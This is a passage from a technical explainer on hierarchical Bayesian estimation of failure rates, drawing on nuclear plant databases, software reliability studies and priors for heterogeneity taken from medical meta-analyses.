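The analyst discards the early draws, and the remaining draws for each pump approximate its posterior distribution. Each draw uses a different α and β, so the results include the uncertainty in α and β that empirical Bayes omits. Free software has made the method practical, and *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* notes that programs can now quickly solve problems that were intractable a decade earlier.

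Simulation can still go wrong without any obvious sign in the final table. Kelly and Atwood ran two chains of draws for α and β on the records of lost power, and the chains still gave different results after more than a million steps. The sampler moved slowly along the same ridge because α and β had a correlation of 0.98. When they described the gamma distribution by its mean and relative spread instead, the chains gave matching results within a few thousand steps. Kelly and Atwood advise running several chains from different starting points and checking every parameter.

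Both the two-stage method and simulation depend on the hyperprior. Longer records make the estimated rates of the systems in the group more precise, but they don't add systems to the group. Bunea and colleagues point out that with about ten plants, the data never overwhelm the hyperprior, however long the plants run. The choice of prior for the between-system spread therefore needs its own evidence.

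### When the same failure counts twice

Bunea and colleagues criticise most empirical Bayes methods for using the target's data twice, once to estimate the prior and again to update it. In a full hierarchical model, the target's record also informs α and β, so using the data in both places is not necessarily an error. The hierarchical model applies the shrinkage formula to every possible pair of values and averages the results, weighted by each pair's probability given all the data. The more serious problem with empirical Bayes is that it applies the formula to a single pair as if those values were certain.

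Leaving the target out of the estimate does not solve this problem. Fitting only the other nine pumps by empirical Bayes gives an α of about 1.02 and a β of about 2.4 thousand hours. The estimate for the pump with 22 failures in 10,500 hours is then 1.78 per thousand hours, compared with 1.94 when all ten pumps are fitted and about 1.99 in the full hierarchical analysis. A rate near 2 would be unusual in a population that resembled the other nine pumps. In the full model, this pump's data can raise the estimate of how much pumps differ, but a prior with fixed α and β stays the same.

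Real double counting can occur when an owner uses a published industry distribution. Suppose a database combines the records of fifteen plants, and one of them uses the resulting distribution as its prior and updates it with its own failures. Those failures already helped determine which values of α and β are probable, and the update counts them again as if they were new. This makes a plant with a bad record look worse than it should and a plant with a clean record look better than it should. The effect is small if a hundred plants contributed but can be large if only three did.

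*ZEDB Data Base* (Becker, Camarinopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes how the German database avoids counting a plant's failures twice. The database uses all the plants for its generic values. To estimate the rate at a particular plant, it builds a prior from the other plants and then updates it with that plant's own record. If the prior retains the full uncertainty about the hyperparameters, this gives the same answer as analysing all the plants together.

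Analysts can make a similar mistake with the hyperprior. Kelly and Atwood discuss a study of digital control equipment that based the limits of its hyperpriors on the same data it then analysed. The limits were too narrow and ruled out large values of the spread that the data would have supported. Kelly and Atwood conclude that a hyperprior should not be based on the observed data.

### A German database and its transformers

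By the end of 2013, ZEDB held records from 21 nuclear plants, 19 of them in Germany. The records cover about 18,200 components, such as valves, pumps, circuit breakers and emergency diesel generators, with a combined operating experience of about 336,000 years. ZEDB also includes faults that didn't stop a component from doing its job, but its estimates exclude them. Even in a collection this large, a quarter of the groups of comparable components had no failures.

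Becker and colleagues use generator transformers to show what the hierarchical model changes. Nine times in 4.83 million hours, a transformer failed to transmit power. Becker and colleagues estimated the failure rate once on the assumption that every plant has the same rate, which they call homogeneous, and once with ZEDB's hierarchical model. The results are in failures per million hours:

| Model | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Mean |
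|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 1.05 | 1.90 | 3.12 | 1.97 |
| Hierarchical | 0.34 | 1.45 | 5.74 | 2.17 |

The means differ by only a tenth, but the hierarchical interval is much wider. Its upper end is 17 times its lower end, compared with three times for the homogeneous model. At the upper end, a transformer would fail about once in 20 years of operation under the hierarchical model and once in 37 years under the homogeneous one. The difference will hardly affect a safety analysis that uses only the mean, but it might matter to a buyer deciding whether to keep a spare transformer.

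Becker and colleagues prefer the wider interval because two of the 15 plants fell outside the homogeneous one, and they expected at most one to. This is not strong evidence, since a 90% interval leaves out one value in ten even if the model is right. A better reason is that the two intervals describe different quantities. The homogeneous interval gives the uncertainty about a single rate assumed to be the same for all plants, so more data from any plant will narrow it. The hierarchical interval also includes the differences between plants, which remain however much data accumulates. The owner of a new plant needs the wider interval because they don't know where its transformer falls in the range across plants.

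### Estimates tested on later failures

Analysts can test whether pooling helps by estimating failure rates from early records and comparing them with the rates in later records. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav did this for five types of component at US nuclear plants in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018). They used nine methods to estimate each plant's rate from the failures of 1998 to 2000, then compared the estimates with the plant's raw rate from 2001 to 2015.

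The plain industry average, Stein's method, and a version of empirical Bayes that does not assume a gamma distribution had the lowest overall error, in some cases about half that of the plants' own raw rates. Gribok and colleagues were surprised that the average did so well, because a statistical test had rejected the idea that all plants share one rate. Three years of records are often too short to show how plants differ, and ignoring real differences can then produce less error than estimating them badly. The other versions of empirical Bayes fell in a middle group with the raw rates.

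The overall figures don't show how often pooling made an individual plant's estimate worse. For motor-driven pumps, the best empirical Bayes method was less accurate than the plant's own raw rate at 33 of 99 plants. Across all five component types, it was less accurate in 75 of 218 cases, or about a third. Some of these cases may be due to chance in the later records, which Gribok and colleagues had to treat as the truth. But they warn that the loss of accuracy can be severe for a plant with unusually many failures, because pooling pulls its estimate down towards the average. Before relying on the lower estimate, the owner of such a plant should look for a cause of failure that similar plants don't share.

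### The logit-normal model

Gamma and beta distributions are convenient, but they have no simple place for what the owner knows about age, load or design. The logit-normal model does. It gives the log-odds of failure a normal distribution:

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = μ + τzᵢ, where zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1)

The hyperparameter μ is a typical system's log-odds of failure, and τ measures how much the log-odds vary between systems. If μ is −4 and τ is 1, the median failure probability is 1.8%, and 90% of systems have a probability between about 0.4% and 8.7%. A few unreliable systems raise the average to 2.8%. For failures over time, applying the same structure to the logarithm of the failure rate gives the rate the lognormal distribution that ZEDB recommends.

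The best reason to prefer this model is that it can include covariates and link subgroups. A covariate such as age becomes one more term on the right-hand side. If each decade adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a machine ten years older than another has 1.65 times the odds of failure. With age in the model, τ describes only the differences that age does not explain. Terms for two factories can link subgroups in the same way.

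It also suits groups whose failure probabilities range over several orders of magnitude. A gamma distribution can represent such a range only with an α well below 1, which puts a great deal of probability on rates very close to zero. On a log scale, a wider range just means a larger τ. Kelly and Atwood note that when τ is 1.4 on the logarithm of the rate, the 95th percentile is 100 times the 5th. Stating the spread as a ratio also makes it easier to compare with the spread in other families of systems.

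A model with normally distributed log-odds has no simple shrinkage formula. The binomial likelihood and the normal distribution do not combine into a standard form, so the analyst needs simulation or numerical integration. The model can handle a system with no failures if it uses the counts themselves. Shortcuts that average raw log-odds fail, because that system's raw log-odds are minus infinity. For a modest group with no covariates, the extra work may change the estimates little. On the records of lost outside power, Kelly and Atwood's lognormal model gave a mean of 0.10 losses a year and a 90% interval of 0.02 to 0.24, close to the gamma result. The choice of distribution matters more when the systems differ widely.

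## How far one peer's failure should move the estimate

In the opening example, one peer's failure raised the operator's estimate nearly fivefold because all the generators shared one design. Suppose instead that flaws arise separately in each machine, and the operator knows that exactly 10% of the factory's generators are flawed. If a peer fails, the probability that it is flawed still rises from 10% to 69%. But the target's failure probability stays at 2.9%, because the operator already knew how common flaws were.

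A peer's failure changes the estimate only if the hyperparameters are uncertain, as in the two-stage models. How far the estimate should move therefore depends on how unsure the owner was about the group's average failure probability and how closely individual systems follow it.

### A formula for one peer

The logit-normal model turns this into a short formula, provided the peer has had enough failures for its raw log-odds to be roughly normally distributed around the true value:

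μ ~ Normal(m, σ²)

θ_target and θ_peer ~ Normal(μ, τ²), independently given μ

y ~ Normal(θ_peer, s²)

Here m is the owner's prior estimate of the group mean μ, and σ is the owner's uncertainty about that estimate. The two systems' true log-odds of failure are θ_target and θ_peer, and the peer's record gives an estimate y of θ_peer, with standard error s.

The peer's estimate can differ from m because the owner was wrong about the group (variance σ²), because this peer is unusual (τ²), or because its record was lucky or unlucky (s²). The variance of y is the sum of all three. The target has only the first in common with the peer, so the covariance between θ_target and y is σ². For normal distributions, the expected value of one quantity moves by the covariance divided by the variance of the other, which gives

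new mean for the target = m + [σ²/(σ² + τ² + s²)] × (y − m)

The fraction in brackets is the share of the gap between y and m that the owner should attribute to the whole group. It is zero when the population is known (σ = 0). The target's remaining variance is σ² + τ² − σ⁴/(σ² + τ² + s²).

Suppose an owner expects a typical generator to fail on 0.1% of starts, with σ = 1.5. The owner is then 90% sure that the typical failure probability is between about 0.0085% and 1.2%. A peer then fails 4 times in 200 starts, or 2%. On the log-odds scale, m is −6.91 and y is −3.89, a gap of 3.01. The usual approximation for s² is 1/failures + 1/successes, which here is 1/4 + 1/196, or 0.255. If τ is 1, the target's estimate moves by 2.25/(2.25 + 1 + 0.255), or 64%, of the gap. Its log-odds rise by 1.94, which multiplies its odds of failure by about 7.

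The last column of the table adds an own record of 2 failures in 2,000 starts:

| Between-system spread τ | Share of the gap passed on | Central estimate, no own record | Central estimate, 2 failures in 2,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.2% | 0.29% |
| 1 | 64% | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.11% |

The target's own record has a raw failure rate of 0.1%, the same as the owner's prior estimate, so without the peer the central estimate would be 0.10% in every row. At τ = 1, the peer's failures raise it only to 0.15%. The prior and the peer's record together give the target's log-odds a mean of −4.97 and a variance of 1.81, while the target's own record gives a mean of −6.91 and a variance of 0.50. Weighting each mean by the inverse of its variance gives the target's own record 78% of the weight. The normal approximation is less reliable with only two failures, but with the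 exact binomial likelihood for the target's record, the peer raises the estimate by nearly the same ratio, from 0.09% to 0.13%.

More data on the same peer has a limited effect. At τ = 1, one failure in 50 starts would raise the target's central estimate to 0.5%, and four in 200 would raise it to 0.7%. Even if the owner knew that the peer's true failure probability was exactly 2%, the estimate would be only 0.8%, because that peer might be unusual. A second peer with a similar record would make that less likely. If the four failures in 200 starts came from two peers, with two in 100 each, the target's estimate would rise to 0.95%.

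### Why a wide spread is not reassuring

An owner who believes that systems differ a great deal can fairly say that a peer's failure means little for the target. It doesn't follow that the target is safe. The central estimates above are medians, but the chance that the target fails on its next start is the mean of its possible failure probabilities, and a few high values can raise the mean a long way. For the owner with no record on the target:

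| τ | Chance of failure on the next start, before the peer's record | After the peer's record | 90% credible interval for the failure probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34% | 1.6% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 1.6% | 0.08% to 5.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.006% to 12% |

The peer's failures raise the chance by a smaller factor as τ grows, from nearly five at τ = 0.5 to less than two at τ = 2. But the chance is highest in the last row, both before and after accounting for those failures. If systems vary this much, the target may be one of the bad ones whatever happened to the peer, and only the target's own record can rule that out.

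### Three software products with perfect records

Engineers often argue that a new system must be reliable because similar ones have never failed. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, examined this argument for safety-critical software, which nobody can test for long enough to demonstrate the reliability required. They count products as similar if an assessor would judge them exchangeable, meaning that the assessor would not expect beforehand that any one of them will prove more reliable than another.

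They use the beta-binomial model and treat every pair of a and b within some region as equally credible. Three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright calculated the probability that a fourth will get through 10 million demands, with and without a clean record of the same length on the fourth product itself. Four of their twelve priors give these results:

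| Prior for the family | No data | Own clean record only | Three clean peers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 1, b from 1 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| a from 0 to 2, b from 1 to 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Average failure probability at most 1 in 100,000 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| a and b almost known (about 0.01 and 10) | 0.870 | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.993 |

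With the wide priors in the first two rows, thirty million failure-free demands on the peers raise the probability to about 0.75, while ten million on the product itself raise it above 0.9. For an assessor who already has the product's own record, adding the peers' record reduces the chance of a failure in the next 10 million demands from about 4% to 1% in the first row. Littlewood and Wright consider this improvement modest but worth having, since the evidence costs the developer little. The peers' record adds almost nothing in the third row, where the assessor was already so confident that failure-free evidence could hardly improve the estimate, and nothing in the last row, where the assessor almost knows the population.

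The recurring 0.75 led Littlewood and Wright to conjecture that if k − 1 products have survived a long period, the probability that the next one survives equally long tends to (k − 1)/k. A rough calculation supports this for the wide priors. A product's chance of surviving n demands falls approximately as n⁻ᵃ, so a long clean record is plausible only if a is close to zero. If all values of a are equally credible, the chance that j products all survive n demands is about 1/(j ln n). Dividing the value for k products by the value for k − 1 gives (k − 1)/k. For a single product with no data, the approximation gives 1/ln(10,000,000), or 0.06, which matches the first row.

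The 0.75 therefore depends mainly on the number of peers and hardly at all on how long they ran. On this approximation, if the three earlier products had each completed a billion demands without failure instead of 10 million, the fourth product's probability of surviving 10 million would be only about 0.79. It would take 99 failure-free peers to reach 0.99 over as many demands as each peer had completed.

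How much a product's own record counts as evidence also depends on the prior. Littlewood and Wright cite earlier work in which a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. A flat prior for the failure probability gives this result. The wide priors above are much more favourable because they make failure probabilities extremely close to zero quite plausible. Littlewood and Wright offer their figures as illustrations and say they would be suspicious of any change to the assumptions that led to much higher confidence.

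### When one of several peers has failed

In a follow-up report, *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, Littlewood and Wright (1996) ask how much a single failure in one earlier product would "spoil things". In their simple model, each product is either perfect or fails with a small known probability on each demand, and the share of perfect products in the family is unknown.

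Suppose every value of the share of perfect systems is equally credible at first, and each peer has run long enough that a faulty one would almost certainly have failed. If none of three peers has failed, the target has an 80% chance of being perfect, compared with 50% when there are no peers. The chance is 60% if one of the three has failed and 20% if all three have. In this model, further failures in the same peer don't change the estimate, because the first one already proved that peer faulty.

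An assessor with this prior expected half of the peers to be faulty, so one failure among three makes the target look slightly better than it did with no peers. An assessor who expected 90% of products to be perfect, with a prior worth ten earlier products, would lower that estimate to 85% after the same results.

The target's own record reduces the effect of the peer's failure. Suppose the target has a clean record so long that a faulty product would have only a 5% chance of matching it. This multiplies the odds that the target is perfect by 20. The chance that it is faulty is then 1.2% if all three peers are clean and 3.2% if one has failed. Littlewood and Wright show for their general model that the peers' records change the relative odds of any two values of the target's failure probability by a factor that doesn't depend on the target's own record. But after a long clean record, the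 high values are so unlikely that multiplying their odds changes the estimate only slightly.

### A prior built from one peer

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use one earlier study to support a new one. They often predict the new study's true effect from earlier studies and use that prediction as the prior, called a meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2026) shows that the method still works with only one earlier study. Updating the MAP prior with the new data gives the same answer as analysing both studies together.

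Röver and Friede mostly assume a flat prior for the group mean, which in the formula above means letting σ grow without limit. The whole gap is then passed on, so the prediction for the target is centred on the peer's estimate y. For a given τ, its variance is

s² + 2τ²

The between-system variance τ² counts twice because both the peer and the target may differ from the group mean. Using the peer's own posterior as the target's prior would leave out the 2τ² and make the estimate too confident. In a related case, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old system's reliability distribution as the new system's prior gives optimistic predictions after testing, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable.

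For the peer with 4 failures in 200 starts and τ = 1, the MAP prior has a median of 2% and a 90% interval from 0.17% to 19%. The earlier calculation gave a median of 0.7% because that owner had reason to expect a failure probability near 0.1%. A flat prior is reasonable for the effect of a treatment about which little is known, but for rare failures it discards what owners usually know about the reliability of such machines.

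### Counting the peer's record at a discount

Some analysts discount a peer's record directly. They raise its likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1, so that with a₀ = 0.1, 4 failures in 200 starts count as 0.4 failures in 20. The result is a power prior, and its weakness is that nobody has an obvious way to choose a₀. In the normal model, Röver and Friede give the power that matches a MAP prior with a fixed τ:

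a₀ = 1/(1 + 2τ²/s²)

For the generator peer, a₀ is 0.34 if τ is 0.5, 0.11 if τ is 1 and 0.03 if τ is 2, so its 200 starts count as about 68, 23 or 6 starts on the target. *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) relates the power to I², a common measure of heterogeneity that here equals τ²/(τ² + s²). a₀ is then (1 − I²)/(1 + I²).

A fixed discount is a poor rule because the right power falls as the peer's record grows. If the peer had 40 failures in 2,000 starts, s² would be a tenth as large, and at τ = 1 the formula would give a power of about 0.013 instead of 0.11. The 2,000 starts would then count as about 25, compared with about 23 for the original 200. An analyst who kept a₀ at 0.11 would count them as about 226. However long the peer's record becomes, it never counts for more than about 1/(2τ²) failures, which is half a failure at τ = 1.

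Statisticians call such an equivalent number of observations the effective sample size. Röver and Friede calculate it for a trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. The randomised trial had only 20 patients. Its hazard ratio was 0.51, meaning the disease progressed at about half the rate under treatment, but the 95% interval ran from 0.12 to 2.20. Observational data on 70 other patients gave a similar ratio of 0.53. The analysts expected some difference between the two kinds of study, so they gave τ a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, which makes small values most probable and values above 1 unlikely. Under this prior, the 70 patients count as 26. Including them narrowed the trial's interval to 0.19 to 1.39, which would otherwise have required 24 more patients.

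A larger study can lose an even greater share of its weight. In Röver and Friede's second example, a heart-failure trial with 3,445 patients counts as only 399 patients in the analysis of a planned trial with 1,300, although the prior for τ has half the scale. More patients reduce s², but they provide no information about how much the two trials differ. The new trial's own data will have at least 61% of the weight in its estimate. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (2020) derives such limits to address the worry that a large outside data set might overwhelm a small one.

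An effective sample size depends on how the analyst defines it. Röver and Friede use the definition from *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019), under which collecting N new observations raises the expected effective sample size by exactly N. Earlier definitions lack this property. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes two alternatives for the same prior, one that tends to give high counts for mixture priors and one that tends to give very low counts. An owner who reports that a peer's record is "worth 23 starts" should say which definition they used.

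### Whether the data can correct a wrong spread

With a fixed τ, the target's estimate moves by the same share of the gap, however large the gap is. If τ is uncertain, the share can change. In *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*, Röver and Friede (2018) moved the estimates of two studies further and further apart. As the gap grew, a high τ became more probable, so the target study borrowed less from the other one, until its interval hardly changed. They regard this as a useful safeguard.

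*How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* (Weber, Hemmings and Koch, 2018) compares two trials of omeprazole for indigestion that had almost identical protocols but were run in different regions. The first found a large benefit, with a log odds ratio of 0.74, and the second found almost none, at 0.14. When the first trial was used as the prior for the second, the second trial's estimate ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 depending on the prior for τ, the spread of true effects between trials. The data barely changed the distribution of τ. Weber and colleagues concluded that the assumed spread, rather than the observed disagreement, determined how much the second trial's estimate borrowed from the first.

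Röver and Friede's own simulations support part of this criticism. They paired a target study of 25 patients with another of 400, using the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5. The 95% intervals for the target contained the true value in 93% of simulations when τ was actually 0.5, but in only 84% when it was 1 and 79% when it was 2. Doubling the prior's scale raised the last two figures to about 92% and 90%. The model borrows less when the records clearly conflict, but a small target study rarely provides enough evidence of a conflict.

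The owner of a system with no record of its own is in an even weaker position, with nothing to compare the peer's record against. With a flat prior for the group mean, a single peer provides no information about τ, the spread between systems, so the posterior for τ is the same as its prior. One remedy is to learn the usual spread from other groups. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) estimated how much effects vary across 1,635 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews and used the result as a prior for single trials. In the paper's tests, this prior performed much better than assuming that effects do not vary between studies.

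## Setting the prior for between-system spread from past data

Failure records from a few similar systems provide only limited information about τ, the between-system spread. The records differ partly because the systems' failure probabilities differ and partly by chance, and with so few systems it is hard to separate the two.

Suppose each generator in a group has about 4 failures in 200 starts, which gives its raw log-odds a standard error of about 0.5, and suppose the true τ is also 0.5. A simple estimate of τ² takes the variance of the raw log-odds and subtracts the 0.25 expected from chance alone. If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. With normally distributed errors, the result is negative in 39% of groups of three generators, 26% of groups of five and 12% of groups of ten.

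If the estimate of τ is zero, the model treats all the generators as identical, and the analyst gets complete pooling without having argued for it. Another group of generators from the same factory could easily give a τ of 1 and much less pooling. Van Zwet and colleagues warn of such swings in medical meta-analysis. In their view, τ can be estimated well from the data with more than about ten studies, the prior starts to matter between five and ten, and an informative prior is necessary in practice below five. With two studies, the prior largely determines the amount of pooling.

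Assuming a spread of zero can produce 95% intervals that miss the average effect far more than 5% of the time. Röver, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, simulated six drug trials with 1,425 patients in total. When the true effects varied with a spread τ of 0.4, the 95% intervals from a model that assumed no variation contained the average effect in only 72% of simulations. At a τ of 0.8, they contained it in 46%. Intervals from a model that allowed for variation contained it in about 97% of simulations in both cases.

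But allowing for too much variation can make a real effect harder to detect. When the simulated trials did not differ and the drug had a real effect, the model with an almost flat prior for τ detected the effect in 29% of simulations, compared with 51% for the model that assumed no variation. With a prior that favoured small values of τ, the detection rate was 38.5%.

### What a value of τ means

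When τ is measured on a log scale, 95% of systems have failure rates within a factor of exp(1.96τ) of the median. For two systems picked at random, there is an even chance that one has at least exp(0.95τ) times the failure rate of the other. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives both ratios for a range of τ values. The last column below applies them to generators with a median failure probability of 1%.

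| τ | 95% of systems lie within this factor of the median | Median ratio between two random systems | 95% range around a median of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.68% to 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.38% to 2.6% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 0.14% to 6.7% |
| 2 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.02% to 34% |

In a model of log-odds, the ratios apply to the odds of failure, which nearly equal the probabilities when failures are rare. An engineer may have no opinion about whether τ is 0.5 or 1, but probably has one about whether the worst generators in a fleet fail three or seven times as often as a typical one.

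### Four families of priors

Analysts mostly choose among four kinds of prior for τ:

| Prior | Near τ = 0 | At large τ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | Almost flat | Falls quickly | Resists evidence of a large spread if its scale is too small |
| Half-Cauchy | Almost flat | Falls slowly | Allows absurdly large spreads when there are few systems |
| Uniform | Flat | Flat, sometimes up to a limit | Pools too little when there are few systems |
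| Inverse-gamma, on τ² | Depends on its two numbers | Falls slowly | Results can depend on numbers chosen for convenience |

The half-normal is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, it has a median of 0.34 and leaves a 5% chance that τ exceeds 0.98. A half-Cauchy with the same median leaves a 5% chance that τ exceeds 4.3. At τ = 4.3, 95% of systems would be within a factor of about 4,000 of the median system. The long tail is useful if the analyst has badly underestimated the spread and there are enough systems to reveal the mistake. With two or three systems, the data can't rule out extreme values of τ. Röver, Bender and colleagues found in two examples that the shape of the prior made little difference once its median was fixed, so choosing the scale deserves more thought than choosing the type of distribution.

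A uniform prior on τ without an upper limit needs at least three systems. With one or two, the posterior puts infinite mass on large values of τ, so the systems are in effect not pooled. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior for about five or more groups and using a half-Cauchy or a related distribution for fewer.

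### The case against the near-zero inverse-gamma

Gelman's main target was the inverse-gamma prior for τ² with both of its numbers set to a small value ε, such as 0.001. The examples for the BUGS software used this prior. It makes one step of the Gibbs sampler easy, and many analysts took it to be uninformative. Rewritten for τ, its density is proportional to

τ^(−1−2ε) × exp(−ε/τ²)

For small ε this is close to 1/τ as long as τ is well above √ε, so the prior gives roughly as much probability to the range from 0.1 to 1 as to the range from 1 to 10. It also gives a lot of probability to very small values of τ. The data cannot correct this, because chance alone could always have produced the observed differences between the records, and so the likelihood levels off at a positive value as τ approaches zero.

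The choice of ε then affects the answer. Reducing it from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers the prior's cutoff for small values from about 0.03 to about 0.003, which adds probability where pooling is almost complete. The data don't favour either value of ε.

Gelman illustrated the problem with data on test-coaching programmes in eight schools. With a uniform prior, the data supported standard deviations of up to about 20 points between the schools' true effects. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 lay mostly between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior almost matched it, which pulled the schools' estimates closer together. Setting both parameters to 0.001 gave the prior an even sharper peak near zero. When Gelman kept only three schools, the uniform prior also failed because it left a long tail of unrealistically large spreads. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most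 of that tail.

The effect of an inverse-gamma prior also depends on the unit of measurement. On the log-odds scale, the prior with both parameters equal to 1 has a median τ of 1.2 and only a 2% chance that τ is below 0.5. The same prior that pooled the schools too much would pool a fleet of similar generators too little.

Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy over the inverse-gamma as the default. In most of its simulation settings, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found less bias in τ with half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often. Gelman's objection is therefore strongest against the near-zero version of the inverse-gamma when the true spread may be small.

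### Spreads learned from medical reviews

If there are too few systems to estimate τ, an analyst can look at how much the members of other groups have differed. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* (Turner, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) did this using 14,886 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Half of them contained three studies or fewer, so few could have estimated τ well on their own. Turner and colleagues fitted a single hierarchical model to all of them, with a separate τ² for each meta-analysis, drawn from a shared distribution. This model partially pools the spreads, just as a model of generators partially pools their failure probabilities.

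A log-normal distribution predicted the data better than an inverse-gamma or a gamma. On the log odds ratio scale, the general prior has a median τ of 0.28 and a 5% chance that τ exceeds 1.16. Turner and colleagues also derived separate priors for 80 combinations of outcome and treatment type, which differ considerably. *Two new methods to fit models for network meta-analysis* uses the prior for deaths in comparisons of non-drug treatments, which has a median τ of about 0.17. *Modelling heterogeneity variances in multiple treatment comparison meta-analysis* reports the prior for drug comparisons with subjective outcomes, which has a median τ of about 0.31.

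Van Zwet and colleagues used 18,368 trials from 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least five studies each. They found a median τ of 0.16, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.09 to 0.30. They used a different scale, on which 0.16 corresponds to roughly 0.3 in log-odds, close to Turner and colleagues' figure. Both results come from the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent data sets would be.

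They then tested how well a single trial can estimate a treatment's average effect across similar trials. Because nobody knows the true effects in real trials, they used a simulated copy of the database. The usual 95% interval, which ignores the spread, contained the average effect in 82% of cases. The interval based on the learned priors contained it in 93%. Those priors covered the average effect as well as τ, so allowing for the spread may explain only part of the improvement.

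Among trials with statistically significant results, the usual interval contained the average effect in only 63% of cases, compared with 94% for the interval with the learned priors. An owner who starts looking at a peer because it has just failed faces a similar problem. Like a significant trial, the peer drew attention because of an unusual result, so its raw record will tend to overstate how prone the family is to failure.

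A different collection of past data can give a different prior. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, derived its priors from its own reports. Sturtz, Lilienthal and Bender (2025), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis with empirical heterogeneity priors generated from IQWiG reports*, give a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.2 for odds ratios. Its median τ is 0.13, less than half the Cochrane median. IQWiG has used these priors in analyses of three or four studies since November 2024. Sturtz and colleagues reanalysed 437 earlier cases in which the studies did not clearly disagree. The new method changed the conclusion about whether there was an effect in 47 cases, 41 of them from no effect to an effect. The comparison can't show which conclusions were right.

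### Why failure rates may differ more

Medical priors for how much treatment effects vary between trials are probably too narrow for how much failure rates vary between systems. A trial compares two groups of patients in the same setting, so much of what makes one hospital's patients sicker than another's affects both groups and cancels out. A generator's failure rate isn't measured against a control group, so differences in climate, maintenance and use still affect it.

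Röver, Bender and colleagues make this distinction. They suggest a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 for treatment effects expressed as log ratios, but they chose a scale of 1.0 to predict the remission rate of placebo patients in a new trial for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Predicting that rate is the same kind of problem as predicting the failure probability of a generator with no record of its own. In four earlier trials, between 6% and 15% of placebo patients went into remission. The predicted rate for a new trial was 11%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 34%. The 363 earlier patients provided about as much information about the new trial's rate as 21 patients from that trial would.

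The nuclear examples in the earlier sections also point to larger spreads, all well above the Cochrane median of 0.28. If a published distribution is roughly lognormal, dividing the logarithm of the ratio between its 95th and 5th percentiles by 3.29 gives τ. For the German generator transformers, this gives about 0.86, which is slightly too high because the published interval also includes uncertainty about the hyperparameters. The gamma distribution that Kelly and Atwood fitted to losses of outside power has a standard deviation of 0.78 on the log scale. For the ten pumps, the standard deviation is about 1.7, although those pumps may not belong in one group. Three examples are too few to establish a typical value, and textbook cases may have been chosen because they vary.

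An owner could build a proper reference collection by doing this for many component types, but each published distribution must describe differences between plants. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the transformers' homogeneous interval, which does not measure how plants differ.

### Choosing a prior without a reference collection

An owner without such a collection can start from the table of ratios. The owner names the largest factor F by which systems in the group could plausibly differ from the median, leaving out about one system in twenty, and chooses a half-normal prior that leaves a 5% chance of a wider spread. Its scale is

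scale = ln(F)/3.84

A factor of 7 gives a scale of about 0.5, and a factor of 50 gives about 1.0. Röver, Bender and colleagues describe an analysis of breast cancer screening that used the same reasoning to get a scale of 0.18 from a factor of 2. For failure probabilities, 1.0 is a sensible starting point. The owner can reduce it towards 0.5 if the systems share a design, maintenance and conditions of use, or if covariates account for the main differences.

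The prior can be checked by calculating the most information the peers' records could add. Even unlimited data on unlimited peers would be no more informative than about 1/τ² failures on the target. At the median of the prior with scale 1.0, this limit is about 2 failures, or 220 starts at a failure probability of 1%. With scale 0.5, the limit is about 9 failures, or 880 starts. A smaller scale is more suitable if the owner thinks 220 starts is far too few for a group of nearly identical machines.

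Röver, Bender and colleagues regard overestimating τ as less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ brings the analysis closer to treating each study separately. However, overestimating τ is not always cautious after a peer has failed. For the generator with 2 failures in 2,000 starts, raising τ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the central estimate made after the peer's failures from 0.29% to 0.11%. An owner with a good record can therefore use a large τ to justify disregarding a peer's failures.

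The owner should fix the main prior before looking at the failure records, then repeat the analysis with half and twice its scale. Röver, Bender and colleagues warn that running many alternatives can produce ambiguous or inconsistent conclusions. The owner should therefore also decide in advance what to do if the results disagree. If the three scales lead to different decisions about the target, the most useful new evidence is usually more exposure on the target.

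## Asking experts how much failure rates vary

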